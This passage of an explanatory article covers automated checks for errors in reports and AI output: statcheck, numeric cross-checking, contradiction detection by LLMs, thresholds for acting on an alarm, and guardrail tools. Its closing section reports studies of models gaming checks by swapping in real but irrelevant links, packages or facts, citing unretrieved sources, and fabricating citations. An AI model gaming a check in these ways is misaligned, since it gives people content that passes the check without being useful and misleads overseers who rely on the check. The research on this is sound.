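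The same test works on percentages, which are averages of zeros and ones. He and colleagues describe a set of 24 very long documents containing 83 errors, of which 41.7% concern general knowledge, 30.2% financial knowledge and 28.1% reasoning. The shares add up to 100%, so they pass the check on parts and totals. But no whole number of errors out of 83 gives any of the three percentages. For example, 34 errors would be 41.0% and 35 would be 42.2%, so 41.7% is impossible.

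The smallest total that fits all three shares is 96 errors, split into 40, 29 and 27. The percentages may come from an earlier version of the set. The researchers may instead have averaged the shares from each document, in which case the numbers would not contradict each other. The test doesn't work on the main set of 4,123 errors, because with that many errors any percentage with one decimal is possible.

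### The dispute over statcheck

A second tool, statcheck, tests whether the parts of a reported statistical result agree. Many psychology papers report results in a form like "t(28) = 2.20, p = .036". The t value measures how large an effect is compared with the uncertainty of the data, and the 28 reflects the sample size. The p value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. The first two numbers determine the third, so statcheck recalculates p and compares it with the printed value, allowing for rounding. If the paper had misprinted .036 as .063, statcheck would flag the error and classify it as gross, because the two values fall on opposite sides of the usual .05 threshold.

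For *The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology (1985–2013)* (2016), statcheck co-developer Michèle Nuijten and her colleagues used the program to recalculate more than 250,000 p values from eight psychology journals. Half of the papers with usable results contained at least one inconsistent p value, and one in eight contained a gross inconsistency that may have affected the conclusion.

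In the same year, another researcher, Chris Hartgerink, posted statcheck's results for about 50,000 papers on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. The German Psychological Society objected, partly because some of these public posts reported errors that the papers did not contain.

*Sources of False Positives and False Negatives in the STATCHECK Algorithm* (2016), by the psychologist Thomas Schmidt, explains how such false alarms arise. Researchers who run several tests often adjust their p values upwards, because running more tests makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance. If the researchers in the example had run two tests and doubled the p value to .072, they would have followed good practice, but statcheck would have reported a gross error. Schmidt's objection is serious because statcheck would flag this paper but pass a less careful one that omitted a necessary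 adjustment.

Nuijten and colleagues responded in 2017 by comparing statcheck's output with results that people had checked by hand. Depending on the settings and on how they treated adjusted values, recall was between 85.3% and 100%, and the false-alarm rate was between 0% and 4%. Here too, the share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate of errors. With the lowest recall and the highest false-alarm rate, about 70% of the flags would be correct if one p value in ten were wrong, and about 18% if one in a hundred were.

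The dispute was therefore more about what a flag means than about the arithmetic. A statcheck flag shows that three printed numbers do not fit the standard formula, but not whether the researchers made a mistake or used a different formula and explained it elsewhere in the paper.

### Where the check needs a language model

Fixed rules work for statcheck because the numbers in a standard result always appear together and in the same order. But a report may mention "net assets" on page 3 and "total equity" on page 90, and whether these are the same quantity depends on the company, the date and the accounting definition. A language model can make that judgement, while code does the arithmetic.

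Pang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking*, divide the work in this way for tables in company reports and similar documents. In their example, the 2024 annual report of the mining company BHP, three tables give net assets as 49,120 million US dollars. A different value in any one of them would contradict the other two.

The main obstacle is the number of pairs. A document with 3,000 figures has about 4.5 million pairs, far too many for a large model to judge one by one. Pang and colleagues have one model convert each figure and its surrounding table into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They keep only pairs whose lists are similar, and a larger model then decides whether the two figures in each pair describe the same fact. The process takes about 41 seconds per document on four graphics cards.

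The F1 score for matching was about 90%, about ten points better than earlier methods, but it measures how well the system pairs figures, not how well it finds errors. Suppose a document has 1,000 pairs that really match, and the values disagree in 1% of them. With 90% precision and recall, the system returns 900 correct pairs, including about nine real contradictions, and 100 wrong pairs. Most of the wrong pairs will also have different values, since they describe different things, so there could be up to 100 false alarms. In that case, only about 8% of the alarms would be correct.

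The training method could also make the larger model worse at finding contradictions. Pang and colleagues prepare it without human labels by treating equal numbers in different tables as a sign that they report the same quantity. The model could learn to match figures by their values and so miss figures that report the same quantity with different values. Hiding the values from the model during training would reduce that risk.

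More than 20% of the numerical facts in these documents appear more than once. The rest appear once, so a program can test them only if they are part of a sum, a share or another relation.

A model can also help choose the right rule. In *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text*, Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2026) gave models passages that each contained a known contradiction and asked which of 11 types it was. The types include conflicting quantities, conflicting units and conflicting periods, which call for different checks. A small model they trained for the task chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing. Language models wrote all the passages, which were typically under 90 words, so the task was probably easier than it would be in a full report.

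### How well models find contradictions

A developer can also give a model the whole text and ask whether any parts contradict each other, rather than using it only to match figures. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research showing that people are bad at spotting contradictions, especially when the contradictory statements are far apart. Recent models also miss many.

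| Test | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 891 documents, half with a contradiction | GPT-6 Sol | 84% | 69% |
| 891 documents, half with a contradiction | Perplexity's decision model | 92% | 55% |
| 1,867 sets of documents, 63% with a contradiction | Claude 3 Sonnet | 95% | 57% |
| Reasoning errors in 973 financial documents | GPT-4o | 28% | 57% |
| Reasoning errors in 973 financial documents | Qwen3-14B | 41% | 23% |
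| Reasoning errors in financial documents | Human reviewers | 85% | 44% |

The first two rows come from the October 2026 study by Liu, Xue and colleagues, which compared GPT-6 Sol, an ordinary language model, with five decision models. Decision models choose between fixed verdicts and give a probability for each instead of writing text. The study tested them on ContraDoc, a collection of news articles, stories and Wikipedia pages whose makers added a contradiction to some of the documents. GPT-6 Sol missed 31% of the contradictory documents and wrongly flagged 13% of the others. The precision in the table follows from these results. Perplexity's decision model missed 45% but wrongly flagged only 5%, at less than 1% of the cost.

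Half of these documents contained a contradiction, far more than one would expect in edited text. If only 5% did, precision would fall to about 22% for GPT-6 Sol and about 37% for Perplexity's model. Perplexity's model, though less sensitive, would then be the better tripwire for many purposes.

Contradictions between numbers seem to be among the easier ones to detect. GPT-6 Sol found 90% of the contradictions that involved a number or a negation, compared with 71% of those about other factual content and 40% of those about a person's feelings or point of view. The 90% is based on 63 documents, so the true figure could plausibly be between 81% and 96%. The study also groups numbers with negations, and "he did not attend" next to "he attended" may be easier to spot than two conflicting totals.

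The position of the contradiction mattered more. GPT-6 Sol found 93% of the contradictions that ContraDoc created by inserting a new sentence, but only 53% of those it created by replacing one. An inserted sentence can be close to the statement it contradicts, whereas a replacement removes the original statement and conflicts only with something elsewhere in the text. Contradictory figures in a long report are probably more like the replacements.

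GPT-6 Sol's confidence does not help much in deciding which of its verdicts to trust. Across all kinds of hallucination in the study, it was at least 90% confident in 69% of the verdicts it got wrong.

Gokul and colleagues tested four older models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, on sets of documents like those a search system might return. Claude 3 Sonnet also wrote the contradictions used in the test. When told to reason step by step, it found 83% of the contradictions between two documents but only 45% of those inside a single document. Its precision in the test was 95%, but it wrongly flagged about 5% of the sets without a contradiction. If 5% of sets contained a contradiction, about 38% of its alarms would be correct.

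The financial test by He and colleagues comes closest to checking figures in long reports. They took documents published after February 2025, mostly in Chinese, and had GPT-4o insert 4,123 errors, which five experts then reviewed. For numerical errors, GPT-4o changed a calculation in a paragraph with more than three figures, or altered a value that appeared in two places, sometimes at opposite ends of the document. In their example, a report's text gives growth as 10.9%, but the table below it shows 5.7%.

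These errors count as reasoning errors, along with contradictory dates and clauses. GPT-4o's precision on them was only 28%. Strict scoring is part of the reason, since a model got credit only if it quoted the right sentence and named the right type of error. However, GPT-4o had written the errors itself, which may have made them easier for it to detect. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

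Human reviewers had much higher precision, at 85%, but found only 44% of the reasoning errors. The smallest counts that produce these percentages are 11 correct flags out of 13 and 11 errors found out of 25. If the sample was that small, the reviewers' true recall could be between about 27% and 63%, so the test can't show whether GPT-4o finds more errors than people do.

Scores were much lower for long documents. The best overall F1 score was about 60% for industry reports, which are short, and under 10% for bond prospectuses, which are among the longest. The documents also differ in subject and style, so length may not explain the whole difference. Still, the low scores on long documents are a good reason to have a program extract and match the figures first, because it can compare figures on pages 3 and 90 as easily as figures on neighbouring lines.

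None of these tests evaluates a numbers-only check on reports written by a language model. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does examine such reports, using nine research systems that each answered 100 questions. GPT-5.2 counted the factual and logical contradictions in each report, and the researchers converted the count into a score out of 100. Scores ranged from 76 to 92, and the lowest belonged to the system with the best overall results, a research agent the team had built around Claude Sonnet 4.5. A report with more analysis has more statements that can conflict, so the count may partly measure how much a report contains. It also depends on how many contradictions GPT-5.2 misses or wrongly reports.

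### Figures that agree and are false

A set of figures can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. Lin and colleagues imagine a model that places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre, without any of these claims contradicting another.

Models can easily produce invented figures that agree with each other. If a model invents sales figures for three regions and adds them up correctly, the total will match the parts. An invented figure repeated in the summary and the conclusion also passes, because the program only looks for differences. A model that calculates accurately will therefore set off fewer alarms without necessarily being more truthful.

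The same happens in work by people. In İlter's first audit of scholarly references, the three groups of phantom references (154, 737 and 48) add up to the stated total of 939, and the 17.0% rate is also calculated correctly. The re-audit reduced the count to zero, but a number check would have found no error in the original figures.

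## What to do when a check fires

An alarm means an item has failed one test, and somebody still has to decide what to do about it. The four usual responses differ mainly in how much harm they do when the alarm is false.

| Response | Where it fits | Cost if the item was genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the item and carry on | A doubtful link in a draft that somebody will edit | A minute to open the link |
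| Ask the model to repair it | A dead link in an answer that nobody has read yet | Another model call, and perhaps a worse source in place of a good one |
| Send it to a person | An unfamiliar package, or a reference that may be fabricated | The reviewer's time, and a delay |
| Stop the action | An install command that an agent is about to run | Work that doesn't get done |

Asking the model to repair its output needs a limit on attempts, because a weak model may keep proposing the same dead link. Repair is least suitable for contradictory numbers, because the model may remove the contradiction by changing the correct figure.

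### When an alarm justifies acting

Let p be the probability that a flagged item is really wrong, C_false the cost of intervening on a genuine item, and C_miss the cost of leaving a wrong one alone. Intervening costs (1−p)·C_false on average, and doing nothing costs p·C_miss. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold for intervening is 50%. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10%. Without other information about the item, p, the probability that the alarm is right, is the check's precision at the local base rate. Some interventions take time even when the alarm is right, and that loss should be subtracted from C_miss, the harm of a miss.

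In an invented example, marking a genuine link in a draft wastes one minute of the editor's time, and publishing a fabricated one leads to complaints and corrections equivalent to ten minutes. Marking flagged links therefore saves time overall if more than 1/(1 + 10), or 9%, of them are fabricated. The example check with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2% had a precision of 32% when 1% of items were wrong, so its alarms are worth marking. When only 0.1% of items were wrong, its precision was 4.5%, and marking would waste more time than it saved.

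If nobody will edit the draft, the program can only delete the link or leave it. Suppose deleting a genuine source is as bad as losing 30 minutes. The threshold then rises to 30/(30 + 10), or 75%. Of the three base rates in that example, only the highest, which gives a precision of 84%, justifies deletion.

The rule also helps with links that the check could not classify. In Rao and colleagues' browser audit, nearly half of the links with connection errors were dead, but hardly any of those with 403 errors were, so an editor should look at the connection errors.

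Suppose an agent is about to install a real package that looks suspicious because it is new and has few downloads. Reviewing it takes a person five minutes. If it is malicious, replacing the stolen access keys and rebuilding the computers takes 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. The agent should therefore ask a person if the probability that the package is malicious is above 5/2,405, or about 0.2%. In the earlier example of weak trust signals, where one package in 1,000 belonged to an attacker, about 1.8% of alarms were correct. That precision is very low, but it is about nine times the 0.2% threshold, so the agent should pause.

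Refusing the package outright is harder to justify. If the agent is working overnight with nobody to ask, and refusing would lose half a day (240 minutes), the threshold is 9% and under the rule the agent should install the package. But if the stolen keys opened a customer database and the damage came to 400 hours, the threshold would fall to 1% and the agent should refuse. The decision depends heavily on a guess about damage, so whoever sets the threshold should write the guess down.

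The rule also treats C_false as fixed. At a precision of 1.8%, a reviewer sees about 55 false alarms for each real one and may well start approving packages without reading them, in which case the review still takes time but prevents little.

### How false alarms add up in a document

A false-alarm rate that looks small for one link can be large for a report. If a document has n genuine items and each has an independent chance f of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

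1 − (1 − f)^n

A rule that blocks a whole document after any single alarm is much stricter than the false-alarm rate per link suggests. If the check wrongly flags 1% of valid links, a document with 40 valid links has a 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%, chance of being blocked. At 2%, the chance is 55%. Keeping it below 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.13% per link.

The formula fails when false alarms share a cause. Suppose a badly designed check flags every refused request, and one publisher refuses every request. One document in 20 cites that publisher eight times, and the rest never cite it. With 40 links per document, the false-alarm rate is still 1% per link and the average is still 0.4 false alarms per document, but all of them fall in 5% of the documents, with eight in each.

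Eight alarms in one document would be strong evidence of fabrication, as in the papers that Sakai and colleagues checked, but only if false alarms rarely occurred together. One website can cause several false alarms by refusing requests, so a check should group its alarms by website before counting them. If every request to a site gets the same refusal, the program should report a single "could not tell" for that site.

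### Measuring a check in use

Published error rates may not apply to another organisation's documents, so anyone who runs a check should measure its error rates on their own documents. This means having people label a random sample of alarms, to estimate the check's precision, and another of passed items, to see what it misses.

Suppose a check handles 10,000 links in a month and returns 300 alarms, 8,700 passes and 1,000 undecided results. People label 100 of the alarms and find that 60 are correct. The precision is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 69%, so the check caught about 180 bad links. They also label 400 of the passes and find two bad links, which is 0.5%. At that rate, the check missed about 44 bad links among the 8,700 passes, and its recall is roughly 80%.

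The recall estimate is much less certain than it looks. Two bad links in 400 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.06% to 1.8%, or between 5 and 156 missed links. Even if the precision estimate were exact, recall could be anywhere from 54% to 97%. These figures exclude the 1,000 undecided links, so the report should give that 10% separately.

A sample with no errors also needs an interval. If a check raises no false alarms on n independent genuine items, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for attacks that never succeeded in its tests. For 100 items the limit is about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes nearly 3,000 genuine items with no false alarms. The items should come from many documents and websites, since 100 links to one publisher may amount to little more than one observation.

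A check can get worse without anyone changing it, so measuring it once is not enough. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) had a language model search the web to judge whether citations existed. During the study the searches got worse, the judge failed to confirm real works, and its verdicts shifted towards "fabricated". Naboulsi therefore treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds. An easy safeguard is to run the same few hundred known genuine items through the check every week and watch for a rise in alarms.

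### What current software does

In the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, "tripwire" is a technical term. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes a guardrail as a function that inspects text and returns a result with a field called `tripwireTriggered`. If the field is true, the toolkit raises an error and halts the run. Input guardrails inspect the user's request, output guardrails inspect the final answer, and tool guardrails inspect individual tool calls.

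A link or number check works as an output guardrail. A package check has to run before installation, so it belongs in a tool guardrail, which can allow the call, reject it with a message or halt the run. A message that the package name does not exist lets the model choose another.

Tool guardrails apply only to tools that the developer has defined as functions. They do not cover the built-in shell tool, so a package check written as a tool guardrail would not run when the agent uses the shell to execute `pip install`. For shell commands, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends human approval. The run pauses before the command, and the application can save the run's state and resume it once a person has decided. A developer who prefers an automatic check could replace the shell tool with a custom install function that has a guardrail.

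OpenAI also has a separate Guardrails library. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a triggered tripwire blocks execution by default, but a developer can suppress the error and handle the alarm in the application. It is more worrying that, when a guardrail fails to run, the library by default continues and reports that the tripwire did not trigger. If a package check crashed during a registry outage, the unchecked package would appear to have passed. A strict setting raises an error instead, and the cost rule favours that setting for anything that installs software.

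HaluGate, from the open-source project vLLM, is part of a router, a program that passes each request to a suitable model. A small classifier uses only the user's prompt to identify which requests need checking, and lets creative, coding and opinion requests through unchecked. For the others, a second model marks the parts of the answer that the retrieved documents or tool results do not support. A third model classifies each marked part as either contradicting that material or merely going beyond it.

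*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) gives the average cost per request as

C_gate + q·(C_detect + k·C_explain)

where q is the share of requests that need checking and k is the average number of marked passages. In vLLM's timings the gate typically takes 12 milliseconds and the rest about 64. If half of the requests need checking, the average is 44 milliseconds, compared with 64 for checking everything without a gate, a saving of 31%. vLLM claims an efficiency gain of 72.2% from skipping the roughly 35% of requests that are not factual. That is hard to follow, since skipping 35% of the checks saves about 35% of their cost unless the skipped requests are unusually long.

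HaluGate's gate would be a poor choice for a package check, because invented package names appear in answers to the coding requests it skips. A better gate would search the answer itself for an install command or a web address, which takes almost no time.

Used alone, the second model misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and one in three of its flags is false. The third model can remove false flags, but it examines only what the second has flagged, so the whole system must still miss nearly half of the hallucinations.

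When HaluGate finds a problem, it can log the problem, add a warning that other programs can read, put a warning in the answer, or block the answer. vLLM Semantic Router's *Hallucination Detection* suggests blocking for high-stakes applications, and the feature is off until a developer enables it.

The router can also use two thresholds. In one example, which screens for prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules, it blocks a prompt when its confidence is at least 0.9 and only attaches a warning from 0.4 up to 0.9. If those scores were true probabilities, the cost rule would imply that wrongly blocking a prompt is nine times as bad as missing an attack, and that a needless warning is two-thirds as bad as missing one. Working backwards like this is a quick way to check whether a threshold makes sense.

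### When the answer changes between check and use

A lookup is only valid at the moment the program makes it. Suppose a guide contained an install command for `css-color-stop`, the invented name that somebody registered between April and September 2026. An editor who checked it in April might have ignored the alarm because the command could only fail. By September, the same command would have installed the new owner's code. An unregistered name should therefore have a higher C_miss in a document that people will keep than in a command that runs once.

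A genuine package can also change. If an attacker takes over the maintainer's account after a command passes the check, that command installs the attacker's new version. The remedy is to check right before installing and to install exactly the file that passed. pip can compare a file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, with a stored hash and refuse the file if they differ.

OpenAI also advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. In its toolkit, input guardrails run alongside the agent by default, so a tool may already have run when a check fires. The toolkit can also pause a command until a person approves it. If approval comes days after the check, the program should repeat the lookup before resuming.

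For links, a program can save the date and an archived copy when an address passes, as evidence in case the page later disappears.

### Passing the check without fixing the problem

A model that has to pass a check may substitute something real but irrelevant. It can replace a dead link with the site's home page, or an invented package with an unrelated registered one.

The clearest evidence that training can push a model this way concerns factual claims in general. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out that an answer with one correct fact has the same perfect factual precision as an answer with fifty, and is much easier to write. When they rewarded models for precision alone, the models learned to give shorter, less detailed answers. When they also rewarded detail, a model could still raise its score by adding correct facts that were off topic.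 In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law.

Their solution was a reward with three parts:

F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and overall quality. With this reward, the share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests, the answers contained 23% more correct facts, and their overall helpfulness did not decline. The irrelevant answer is a single reported case, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

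Research agents have a similar problem. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Proof-of-Use* that agents trained on the format of their tool calls and the correctness of their answers learned to call search tools without relying on the results. Liu, Cui and colleagues tested a reward that rejected nonexistent citations, but it sometimes gave an equal or higher score after they replaced a citation with one to a real passage that the agent had never retrieved. However, only 18 of 58,368 training attempts contained such a citation, so the agents hardly used the loophole.

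A better check reduces the problem but doesn't end it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the marks a model earned during training with the verdicts of a stricter panel. Even with the stronger of two training checkers, the panel rejected 15–28% of the criteria that the model had newly learned to satisfy, though some of those rejections may be mistakes.

We don't yet know whether such rewards also explain invented references. Naboulsi found that asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in models that had gone through later training, and that an evaluator that counted sources without checking them would prefer those models' answers. Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven", because the models may have been following the instruction to cite. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

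Direct evidence is missing for links and package names. Neither Rao and colleagues, who repaired links, nor Liu, Liu and colleagues, who restricted install commands, tested whether the replacements were relevant. Djire and colleagues did score usefulness and concluded that reducing invented names is different from giving useful recommendations, but they did not train any model against the check.

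Until someone runs that experiment, it is sensible to have people label a sample of repaired items for relevance as well as existence. The model should also be free to drop an item when it has no real replacement. Permission alone may not be enough, since the models in Naboulsi's study almost never declined to answer even when a line in the prompt allowed it. Those were open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, though, and in a study of newer models that Naboulsi cites, more elaborate instructions raised the share of declined science problems from zero to 27.3%.
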